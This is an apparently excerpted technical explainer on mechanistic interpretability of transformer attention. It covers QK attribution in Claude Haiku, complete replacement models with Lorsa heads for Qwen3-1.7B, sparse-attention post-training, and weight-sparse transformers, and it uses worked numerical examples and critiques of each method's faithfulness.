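Before softmax, a head's score for attending from position $i$ (the query side) to position $j$ (the key side) is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ stays fixed, and the other way round. An SAE trained on the residual stream writes each of the two vectors as a sum,

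$$x_i = \sum_a f_a v_a + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c g_c v_c + r_j,$$

where $f_a$ and $g_c$ are feature activations at the two positions, $v_a$ and $v_c$ are the features' directions, and $r$ is the SAE's bias plus its reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a g_c\,(v_a^\top W_{QK} v_c) + \sum_a f_a\,(v_a^\top W_{QK}\, r_j) + \sum_c g_c\,(r_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_c) + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j.$$

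Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. The first sum has one term for each pair of features, and the other terms involve a bias or an error on at least one side. All the terms together add up to the head's actual score. With 100 active features at each position, the first sum alone has 10,000 terms, so a person reads only the largest.

One of their prompts mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Suppose a head attends from the last "Mary" to "Sue", and two features are active at each token. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern follows what the researchers found. Activations are in brackets, and each cell is the product of the two activations and the pair's fixed weight, already divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

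| Query side | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | $2\times3\times0.5 = 3.0$ | $2\times2\times0.1 = 0.4$ |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" (1) | $1\times3\times0 = 0$ | $1\times2\times1 = 2.0$ |

The pairs add up to 5.4. If the bias and error terms contribute another 0.6, the score is 6.0.

The two large cells represent separate reasons to attend to "Sue": it followed "Mary" last time, and it is part of an aunt's name. If the head applied one combined rule, one row of the table would be a multiple of the other. Neither is, so the table has rank 2. Kamath and colleagues likewise conclude that the real table has rank at least 2, and they call even this a dramatic oversimplification because several other interactions contribute. For example, the query-side bias interacts with general name features, which gives these heads a standing tendency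 to attend to names. The need to represent several interactions may help explain why He and colleagues' Lorsa reconstructed attention poorly when they gave each QK part fewer dimensions.

A position's attention weight depends on the scores at other positions as well as its own. Suppose the only other position is the first "Mary", with a score of 3.0. Then "Sue", with a score of 6.0, gets $e^6/(e^6+e^3) \approx 0.95$ of the attention. Without the 3.0 from the first cell, the score for "Sue" would also be 3.0, and its weight would fall to 0.5. The weight would also fall to 0.5 if the score for "Mary" rose to 6.0, even though the table for "Sue" would stay the same.

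Some architectures complicate the derivation. A normalisation step before the QK weights has to be approximated by a linear one. Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position, so the score also depends on information that isn't in the residual stream.

### Finding the heads that carried an edge

Explaining a head's score is useful only if that head did something relevant. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to an edge. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

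$$a_s a_t\,\bigl(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\bigr)\,A_{ij}^h,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations. Suppose both features are active at 1. A head with an OV connection of 0.6 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 0.54. Another head with a stronger connection, 0.8, but an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of only 0.04, so there is little reason to examine it.

This calculation becomes impractical if the two features are several layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, an effect can pass through any of the 12 or bypass them all, which gives 13 options per layer. That makes 2,197 routes over three layers and about 138 billion over ten, without counting the positions a route can pass through. CLTs have the same problem.

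The researchers tried three ways to place features between successive attention layers, so that no edge passes through more than one attention layer. The first two were multitoken transcoders, which replace attention, and SAEs on attention outputs, which add nodes for each layer's output. Both left errors in the residual stream that accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. For the third, the researchers instead trained SAEs on the whole residual stream at every layer.

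This choice gives up the main advantage of transcoders, because a connection through an MLP is once again a gradient measured on one prompt, as in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and may not hold on another. It also leaves no replacement model, since the SAEs re-express the residual stream while the original attention and MLP layers do the computing. In return, Kamath and colleagues get decomposed scores that exactly match those the original head computed, even if the SAE's features are a poor way to divide them.

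### What the method found in Haiku

The Aunt Sally prompt, for which the older graph was uninformative, now has a two-part explanation. Early on, a small set of heads carries information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it. Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally".

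To test the second part, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads compute their scores, and did not change the information the heads would copy. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is better evidence than most interventions on CLT graphs, which froze attention and so could not have shown an effect on it.

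It is less encouraging that Kamath and colleagues had to change so many heads. They suspect this is because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending, much like the backup heads in the IOI circuit. When they froze the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Their explanation also doesn't yet cover position. For example, if a text contains several names with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title.

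For the multiple-choice question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer "B" to heads that attend to "correct answer" features. The query-side bias always gives these heads some tendency to attend to correct answers, and features for a multiple-choice context strengthen it. To test this mechanism, they suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens for B and injected them on the tokens for A or C, and they report that the results support it. The explanation is incomplete because error nodes hide how information from the question reached the "correct answer" features, which seem to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war.

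Haiku completes the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" with "grand". Ameisen and colleagues had guessed that special heads turn a concept into its opposite, but couldn't test this. The new method identified a limited set of heads whose attention scores depend on "opposite" features on the query side. When the researchers inhibited those features, Haiku began to predict "petit" and synonyms such as "faible".

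The most convincing case is a question that Haiku answers correctly with "Yes": "The color of a banana is yellow?" With "red" instead of "yellow", it answers "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the obvious mechanism, in which Haiku recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the one given. In both graphs, they traced the answer back to fairly generic features on the word "banana", which didn't clearly explain why the answers differed, but the graphs differed in which heads carried the edges.

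Some heads, called concordance heads, attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and write information that leads to "Yes". Others, called discordance heads, attend when the two clash, and write information that leads to "No". Yellow and banana features together raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while red and banana features do the reverse. A graph that sums over heads would hide this mechanism almost entirely.

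Kamath and colleagues then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Even a single head of either kind could flip the answer when its output was scaled up. Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" took larger changes, possibly because a "Yes" requires several checks to succeed, while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

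The concordance heads also seem to check arithmetic. On "18+5=23?", features for numbers five apart interact with the feature for 5 and raise these heads' scores. When the question has 6 instead of 5, the signs reverse. Again, there was no clear evidence that Haiku first computes the sum and then compares it.

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide further evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs. They indicate whether a head's score rises or falls when the same direction appears in both the query and the key, and they tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. The mechanism is therefore less likely to be an artefact of how the SAEs divide the residual stream. The claim that Haiku doesn't compute the answer first has weaker support, since the SAEs could be missing features for that computation.

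### Reasons not to attend

These explanations all focus on why a head attended to one token. Since softmax compares positions, the reason may be that other positions scored low. Transformer Circuits Thread had already listed the nonlinear action of the QK circuit as an open question, and QK attributions explain only the scores that go into that nonlinearity, not the nonlinearity itself. Kamath and colleagues can calculate negative terms at every position, but someone still has to find the important ones by hand.

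The negative terms are probably important. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traced connections between heads without SAEs, using directions taken from each head's own weights. It followed only positive contributions to attention scores, and only in heads that put at least half of their attention on one token. But it also reports that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not fire, and that a head's output generally seems to depend on the balance between a few large positive terms and a few large negative ones.

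It also remains unclear how to label the heads. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt being studied, but don't expect that to be its only role on other prompts. If one head holds several units of behaviour, QK attributions can show which one is active on a given prompt, but the units still share a single node.

### Replacing the heads as well

A complete replacement model (CRM) combines Lorsas with transcoders, so that no dense attention or MLP layer remains, and gives each attention unit its own node. OpenMOSS introduced CRMs on 12 February 2026 in a post titled *Bridging the Attention Gap*, according to the page for *Llamascopium*, its library for training sparse substitutes.

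The same group had taken a step towards this in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which inserted SAEs and transcoders into a model so that the paths through its MLPs and the OV parts of its heads became strictly linear. This removed the need to estimate a node's effect with a gradient. Lorsa heads also take over the job of moving information, which the original heads still do when an SAE is applied to an attention output.

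Lorsa and transcoder nodes fit into one graph because both write a single direction to the residual stream. An earlier node $a$ affects a transcoder feature at the same position just as in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuits. Leaving normalisation aside and holding attention weights at their values for the prompt, it contributes

$$z_a\,A_{ij}^g\,(w_v^h\cdot w_{\text{out},a})$$

to a Lorsa head $h$ at position $i$, if $a$ is at position $j$. Here $z_a$ is the node's activation, $w_v^h$ is the direction the head reads, and $A_{ij}^g$ is the attention weight of its group. Apart from error nodes, any edge that crosses from one position to another must therefore end at a Lorsa node. Chains of heads become chains of visible nodes, which removes the problem of the 138 billion routes and the need for head loadings.

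In the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppose a "Texas" feature on "Dallas" is active at 3, a Lorsa head at "is" attends to "Dallas" with weight 0.8, and the dot product between what the feature writes and what the head reads is 0.5. The feature then contributes $3\times0.8\times0.5 = 1.2$ to the head. If nothing else contributes to the head and its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.7, the head contributes $1.2\times0.7 = 0.84$ to that feature. A graph with frozen attention would instead have a single edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" that sums the contributions of all the original heads.

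### QK tracing on a Lorsa head

The attention weight of 0.8 still needs an explanation, and the bilinear expansion can be used for this in Lorsa too. The residual stream in a CRM is a sum of token embeddings, Lorsa outputs, transcoder outputs, biases and errors. Earlier nodes of the same graph can therefore serve as the query-side and key-side features, without a separate set of SAEs.

For each Lorsa node, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the top pairs of a query feature and a key feature, and the top "marginal" contributors. A feature's marginal value is the sum of its contributions over all its partners. In the table above, the "Mary" feature on the query side has a marginal value of 3.4, and the "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side has 3.0. Marginals give a shorter list but can hide opposing contributions, since a feature that adds 3 with one partner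 and subtracts 3 with another has a marginal value of zero.

These lists explain why the Lorsa head attended to a token, which may not be why an original head did. Lorsa learns its own QK weights and is trained only to match the layer's output, so it could produce the right output with a different attention pattern. Lorsa heads in the original design also share QK weights in groups. If the heads for Qwen do too, two heads from one group have identical QK traces at the same pair of positions, even if one moves a name and the other a date.

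### The Qwen3-1.7B release

The public CRM covers Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* lists the release as Llama Scope 2, dated April 2026. The release includes transcoders and Lorsas, and each unit has a page showing the texts on which it is most active. For a Lorsa head, the page also shows the z pattern, the share of its activation that came from each earlier token. In the graphs, transcoder features are circles and Lorsa heads are triangles.

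Neuronpedia labels the layer 13 Lorsas "16k - k64", which means about 16,000 heads with 64 active per token. If the other layers follow the same pattern, the model's 28 layers have $28 \times 64 = 1{,}792$ active Lorsa heads per token. A ten-token prompt would then give almost 18,000 triangles before pruning, in addition to the transcoder features. The files also seem to hold a separate transcoder for each layer, in which case the same concept may appear in many layers, as Copenhagen did in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison.

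Some of the heads are easy to interpret. One in the last layer is automatically labeled "say 'replace'". According to Neuronpedia, it most strongly promotes the Chinese word for "replace", followed by English forms such as "replacement" and "replace". This shows how the head affects the output, but not when it is active or whether it matters in any circuit.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the tool in April in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* and illustrated it with a Dallas–Austin graph that includes Lorsa nodes. They don't describe the graph's paths or report any interventions on it. The example therefore shows that the tool can produce such a graph, but not that the added nodes give a better explanation than Hanna and colleagues' earlier graph for Gemma, which they tested with interventions.

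### Scores for a graph with more to explain

OpenMOSS's software page and the Neuronpedia release pages give no figures for the size of CRM graphs, their replacement or completeness scores, or their reconstruction errors. They also don't compare replaced attention with frozen attention on the same prompts. The scores that Zhuo and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, with the model's own attention in place, can't be used instead because the model and the training differ.

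Such a comparison would take some work, because each graph requires attribution over every active feature at every position. Zhuo and colleagues call 100 prompts a substantial evaluation for this reason.

The usual scores would also be misleading. A graph with frozen attention uses the original OV weights and attention patterns, so attention adds no error nodes, and leaving the patterns unexplained doesn't lower the graph's scores. In a CRM, each attention step adds a node with its own errors. The extra node also lengthens the path, which lowers the replacement score even though the graph explains more. A lower score would not by itself mean that the CRM is worse.

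### How errors build up

Reconstruction error is still the most serious worry about CRMs. Suppose each replacement component in a 28-layer model adds an error of size 1 to the residual stream, and these errors neither shrink nor grow afterward. With only the MLPs replaced, the total error is about 5.3 ($\sqrt{28}$) if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 28 if they all point the same way. Replacing attention as well adds another 28 errors, which raises the totals to about 7.5 and 56.

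Later layers can make this worse by amplifying earlier errors. If each attention or MLP step enlarges an existing error by 5%, an error from the first step will be about 15 times as large after the remaining 55 steps. The substitutes also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so their own errors may grow.

Attention is sensitive in another way, because an error can change which tokens a head attends to. In the "Mary Sue" example, the scores were 6 and 3. If errors lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 1, the weight on "Sue" falls from 0.95 to 0.73, so more than a quarter of what the head copies comes from the wrong token. The original heads have this problem too when they run on altered inputs, but Lorsa's QK weights add another source of error.

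As with CLTs, adding back each layer's error can prevent errors from building up on a particular prompt, but those errors then become error nodes in the graph. Kamath and colleagues' experience counts against CRMs, since they gave up on two designs with substitutes or SAEs for both halves of every layer because error nodes took over too much of the graph. One of those designs combined transcoders with SAEs on attention outputs, and Lorsa usually leaves more of an attention layer's output unexplained than such an SAE does. However, they didn't test Lorsa, and OpenMOSS has since found better ways to initialise it. The release pages omit the error figures needed to tell whether that is enough.

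Interventions are a harder test, because the recorded errors are correct only for the unchanged prompt. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sensibly requires that a replacement model be able to explain behaviour on its own, and that changing it have the same effect as changing the original. Testing a CRM this way would mean altering a Lorsa head's output or its query-side features, predicting the result from the graph, and making the corresponding change in Qwen3-1.7B with its original heads. Kamath and colleagues could change the inputs to original heads directly. This is harder with Lorsa, because one Lorsa head may correspond to parts of several original heads, or to none in particular.

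## Making a trained model's own attention sparse

Lorsa only approximates an attention layer, so graphs that use it contain errors. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025, later retitled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*), Draye, Lei and colleagues instead kept the model's original heads and trained the model further, with a penalty on the number of tokens each head attends to. The resulting circuits use the model's own heads, so attention adds no reconstruction error. However, the circuits describe the further-trained model rather than the original one.

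A toy experiment shows the intended effect in two small transformers, each with four layers and one attention head per layer, trained to add two-digit numbers. Both models add correctly, but the ordinary one spreads information about each digit over all positions. In the model trained with the sparsity penalty, the first layer attends from each digit of the answer to the digits it depends on, and the second layer looks up the carry only when there is one.

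### A gate on every attention edge

An ordinary head can't ignore a token completely. Softmax gives every position a positive weight, and even a small weight lets some information through. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner had dealt with this in *SPARTAN* (2024), a transformer that predicts how objects affect one another, by adding a gate to each attention edge. An edge here is a pair of positions within one head. If $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the head's query, key and value vectors and $A_{ij}$ is its usual softmax weight, then

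$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\bigl(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i^\top k_j)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The sigmoid function turns the score into the probability that the gate $G_{ij}$ is 1 (open) rather than 0 (closed). If a head of width 64 scores three tokens, softmax uses the scores divided by 8, while the gates use the undivided scores.

| Token | Score | Softmax weight | Chance that the gate is open |
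|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0.67 | 0.9997 |
| Second | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Third | $-8$ | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

If only the first gate opens, the head outputs 0.67 times the first token's value vector. The other weights go unused, so a head can also close all its gates and output nothing.

A token behind a closed gate passes on no content, but it stays in the softmax and so can still reduce the weight on other tokens. Without the second token, the first token's weight would be 0.88 instead of 0.67. A count of open edges does not include this effect.

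The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so they need no new parameters and the pretrained weights load directly. Since a gate that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, training uses the sampled value in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Closing edges at random disrupts the model at first, but Draye and colleagues found that it recovered within a few steps.

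### The loss as a constraint

The expected number of open edges is the sum of the gate probabilities, which is about 1.5 in the example. Training minimises this number over all layers $\ell$ while keeping the next-token loss, $\mathrm{CE}$, at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb E\,|G_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE}(\theta) \le \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|G_\ell|$ for the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. In practice, the researchers alternate between gradient steps on $\theta$ and on a multiplier $\lambda$ in

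$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta \Bigl[\sum_\ell \mathbb E\,|G_\ell| + \lambda\,\bigl(\mathrm{CE}(\theta) - \tau\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$\lambda$ grows when the loss is above the target, which gives prediction more weight, and shrinks when the loss is below it, which increases the pressure to close edges. Suppose closing another 100 edges would raise the loss by 0.01. At $\lambda = 20{,}000$, closing them adds 200 to the training objective through the loss term and subtracts 100 through the edge penalty, so the edges stay open. At $\lambda = 5{,}000$, the loss term adds only 50, so they close. When the loss spiked during one training run, the pressure towards sparsity eased automatically until the model recovered.

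This avoids the arbitrary choice of sparsity level that transcoders require, because the original model's loss can set the limit.

The constraint applies only to average loss, though. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 on one prompt and 0.2 on another. A sparse model that gives 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second has the same average loss but succeeds on a different prompt. Training the sparse model to match the original's whole output distribution, known as distillation, would rule this out. Draye and colleagues mention distillation as a possible extension, but only to save compute and data.

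### How sparse the models became

The first version of the paper covered GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. Later versions replaced the Llama model with OLMo-7B, a larger open model.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Weights trained | all | low-rank changes to attention and MLPs |
| Training steps | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
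| Target loss | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| Edges left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The two percentages describe very different amounts of attention because the texts differ in length. Within 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible edges from a token to itself or an earlier one. If the percentage refers to these, GPT-2's 0.22% is between four and five edges per head for the entire text, or about ten edges per token across all 144 heads, so most heads attend to nothing at most positions. Within 512 tokens, a head has 131,328 possible edges, and OLMo's 0.44% is about 578 of them, or slightly more than one per position on average.

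Draye and colleagues report that the sparse models perform about as well as the originals, but it is not entirely clear how much GPT-2's loss rose. The paper's first version gave GPT-2's original loss as 3.2 and used that as the target, while a later version lists a target of 3.5 for the same dataset and text length. The two figures may come from different measurements. If they don't, the later target allows a rise of 0.3 nats, which would make perplexity (the exponential of the loss) 35% higher. The paper plots downstream benchmark results but doesn't print the scores. Draye and colleagues also acknowledge that tasks needing dense or long-range attention deserve a fuller study.

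A simpler method is to keep the original model and, for each token, cut all but the $k$ largest attention weights in every head. The researchers tried this, and performance fell significantly. Even $k = 1$ keeps 3.1% of the edges in a 64-token text, far more than the sparse GPT-2 uses. The further training therefore did much more than remove edges that were already useless.

### Circuits before and after

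To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues used pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. For the greater-than task, a clean prompt is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", and the corrupted one changes the start year to 1301. They used activation patching to score each head by its effect on the answer. They then kept the highest-scoring heads, ablated the rest, and counted how many heads it took to recover 90% of the model's preference for correct answers. They also ran the test on IOI, on copying repeated text and, for OLMo, on completing the documentation of Python functions. The IOI prompts for OLMo were much longer than usual and described two people meeting again after months apart before one gives the other a ball.

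The largest drop in heads was on copying, where the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. In other comparisons, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, where an edge now means a connection between two circuit components.

The edge counts fall partly because there are fewer heads to connect. Nine heads can form at most 36 pairs and three heads only 3, so going from nine heads to three would cut the edges by over 90% even if the remaining heads were just as densely connected. The 97-fold reduction is too large to explain this way, but the smallest reductions might be explained by it.

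The first version gives more detail on IOI and greater-than, for GPT-2 and the Llama model. On a single sentence, the sparse models needed about a third as many heads to recover 90% of the effect. For edges, the researchers used gradients to estimate each edge's importance, ranked the edges by this score and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. The sparse models needed 50 to 100 times fewer edges for single sentences, and 20 to 50 times fewer when the scores were averaged over hundreds of sentences. These edge counts don't measure faithfulness, because edges with 90% of the total score may not reproduce 90% of the behaviour when run alone, particularly if their effects depend on each other.

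In the first version, the head experiment also treated the two kinds of model differently. The researchers replaced each ablated head's output with its average in the original dense models, but with zero in the sparse models. Zero is a natural value for heads that often write nothing, and averages usually preserve more of a dense model's behaviour than zeros do. So if this choice favoured either model, it was probably the dense one.

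However, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when the researchers ranked heads by their average importance over many greater-than prompts, instead of separately for each prompt. They suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts. If so, sparsity made each explanation shorter but the behaviour as a whole harder to summarise. This matters because circuit research usually aims to explain a whole task, as with the 26-head IOI circuit, and not a single prompt.

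### Cross-layer transcoders on the sparse model

Sparse attention should also make attribution graphs easier to read. An effect can take about 138 billion routes through ten layers of 12 heads, and closed gates remove most of them because they contribute exactly zero. If only one head in each layer has an open gate at the relevant positions, an effect can either pass through that head or bypass it at each layer, which leaves $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes.

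Draye and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 using CLTs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for the attention behind the graph's edges. The much larger drop in pairs makes sense, since the penalty counts the token pairs each head connects, not heads.

Their main example is the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', which the sparse model completes with "small". Pruning reduces the graph from 459 features to 82, most of which fall into four groups: opposites, size, words in quotation marks or brackets, and the final answer. Only a few heads carry much information from "large" to the last position, and at that position they attend almost exclusively to "large". The researchers then split the attention score of one of these heads, in layer 8, into contributions from features, much as Kamath and colleagues did for Haiku.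 Features for large quantities and for opposites contributed most. They conclude that the opposite relation activates the heads, whose OV parts then turn the representation of "large" into one of "small". The same analysis of the original GPT-2 took more compute and gave a much more complicated circuit.

The graph has a replacement score of 0.82, about the same as ordinary GPT-2 graphs made with CLT-Forge. This is expected because frozen attention adds no error nodes, whether or not it is sparse. The graph differs from the original GPT-2 because further training changed the model and a CLT then approximated the changed model's MLPs.

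### Fewer edges are not always clearer ones

Researchers were interested in sparse attention as an aid to interpretation before circuit tracing existed, but an early test gave negative results. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers whose attention weights could be exactly zero, to see whether the few attended positions would point to a few influential words. They found no such mapping, and influence remained widely spread across the input words. As attention became sparser, it also agreed less with other measures of which words mattered. This is probably because attention operates on internal vectors, each of which already mixes information from many words.

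This objection is weaker when every attention layer is sparse, because the earlier mixing also has to pass through a few visible edges. The addition model and the "large" example suggest that these edges are sometimes easy to interpret.

A deeper problem is that the penalty counts edges regardless of what they carry. Suppose two heads attend from the same position to the same earlier name, and one copies the name while the other copies its grammatical role. The penalty counts two edges, but it would count only one if a single head copied both. It therefore favours packing several units of attention behaviour into one head, which makes attention superposition worse. Lorsa's one-direction heads instead favour putting these units in separate heads.

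*Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small models, trained on simple stories, that learn to switch off all but their strongest neurons and attention units. Their circuits became more localised, and so clearer, even though the models did not become sparser overall.

### Whose circuit is it?

The smaller circuits are real circuits of the sparse models, but most of the evidence suggests that they are not circuits of the original models, at least at the level of individual heads.

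The reduction in size is evidence that the sparse model's circuit is not the one the original model uses. Recovering 90% of the original GPT-2's copying behaviour takes 61 heads, so the 9 heads that are enough in the sparse model would almost certainly fall well short in the original. The ranking may not have found the smallest set of heads, but it would have to be off by a lot to change this conclusion. Training also changed the MLPs in both models, so they may now do some of what attention did before.

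The objective also gives no reason to expect the sparse model's edges to match the pretrained model's. *SPARTAN* justifies penalising edges by arguing that an unnecessary edge adds to the penalty, while a model without a necessary edge predicts badly, so the best model should have exactly the edges that the data require. But the pretrained model may have used different edges, and the loss depends on that model only through the target $\tau$.

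Draye and colleagues have described their results in different ways. In the first version of their paper, they call sparsity a tool for "surfacing the minimal functional backbone underlying model behavior", which suggests that the small circuit already existed in the original model. But they also say there that post-training "rewires the internal computation of LLMs in a non-trivial way", and the experiment with cutting small weights supports the second description. In the latest version, they compare the circuits of the dense and sparse models and say that they don't aim to preserve the original circuit. Barez and colleagues accordingly list the method among ways of making models interpretable by design. On that view, the sparse model is the one to deploy, and it doesn't matter how the original worked.

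A model made sparse may keep its overall strategy even if the heads change. Copying in the sparse models still depends on induction heads, the standard explanation for copying in dense models. But if the researchers are right that the sparse GPT-2 uses different circuits for different greater-than prompts, its strategy on that task may have changed.

In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) concludes that a model adapts to whatever gates are placed on its attention edges if its parameters can still change. He trained a transformer with 31 million parameters together with separate gates that scale its attention weights. Perplexity was 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with fixed random gates, so learning which edges to favour hardly helped. When he instead added gates to an already trained model and kept that model frozen, perplexity was 37.29 with learned gates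 and 46.86 with random ones, compared with 37.32 for the original model.

His study is small, and his gates are separate from the model's queries and keys, unlike those of Draye and colleagues, so the result may not apply directly to their method. But it does weaken the argument that a sparse model must have kept the original model's important edges if its loss is the same.

Freezing the model's original weights would be a more faithful way to make its attention sparse. In Qwen3-1.7B, Aquino-Michaels froze these weights and trained gates to select 64 of 512 positions for each token in each head. Perplexity rose only from 11.52 to 12.24, and choosing the 64 largest attention weights directly gave 11.57. A circuit traced through such a model would use the original heads unchanged. But it would probably be much harder to read, because 64 edges per token in each head is more than fifty times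 as many as the post-trained OLMo uses.

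## Small models trained with sparse weights, and bridges to dense ones

Post-training can make an existing model's attention sparse, but it leaves the weights dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models from scratch with almost all weights at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and a circuit can use the model's own neurons, without a transcoder or error nodes. The OpenAI researchers also trained "bridges" between a sparse model and a dense one so that the sparse model could stand in for the dense one.

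### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

After every optimiser step, the training procedure keeps the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has the entries 0.9, 0.05, $-0.4$ and 0.1 and may keep two, it keeps 0.9 and $-0.4$. The other two still receive gradients, so a later step may make one of them large enough to be kept. All weights can be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed falls over the first half of the run.

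Training with sparse weights discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels. If a concept occupied 50 channels, every neuron that used all of it would need 50 input weights instead of the one needed for a concept in a single channel.

### Circuit size at a fixed task loss

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it closes a list with `]` or `]]`. In a third, it follows a variable with `.add` if the variable holds a set, or `+=` if it holds a string.

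The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, attention channels (single entries of a head's query, key or value vector), and reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, the researchers train a number $\tau_i$ for each node and keep the node if $\tau_i$ is positive. They minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}} + \kappa \sum_i \mathbf 1[\tau_i > 0],$$

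where the first term is the loss on the task, the sum counts the remaining nodes, and $\kappa$ sets the price of a node. Deleted nodes take their average value over the pretraining text. The same nodes stay or go at every position and on every prompt, so a circuit has to cover the whole task.

The researchers then look for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Their interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of remaining edges across the 20 tasks.

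At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes in the sparse model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The 16-fold figure probably overstates the sparse models' advantage somewhat, because the pruning removes nodes but not individual edges. If ten channels feed ten neurons, that counts as 100 edges in a dense model, even if most of those weights hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of those weights are zero and aren't counted. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on two-layer models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits for matching pronouns to names and for a simplified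 version of IOI. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the task, a string opens with either `("` or `('`, and the model has to end it with the matching mark.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine the embeddings of the opening tokens `("` and `('` and write to two residual channels. Channel 985 is positive on both tokens, so it detects an opening quote of either type. Channel 460 is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it distinguishes the two types.

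Head 82 in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, where the key is large. It copies the classifier's sign to channel 83 at the last position, and that sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and 20 other tokens each get 0. The quote's attention weight is then $e^6/(e^6+20) \approx 0.95$. If the classifier is $+1$ for a double quote and $-1$ for a single quote, the head outputs about $+0.95$ or $-0.95$.

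Unlike most attribution graphs, this explains the QK part of the head as well as the OV part. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they examined by hand, removing leftover nodes and testing their descriptions with activation patching. They also tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value over the whole pretraining distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero, so the constant accounts for most but not all of what the query does.

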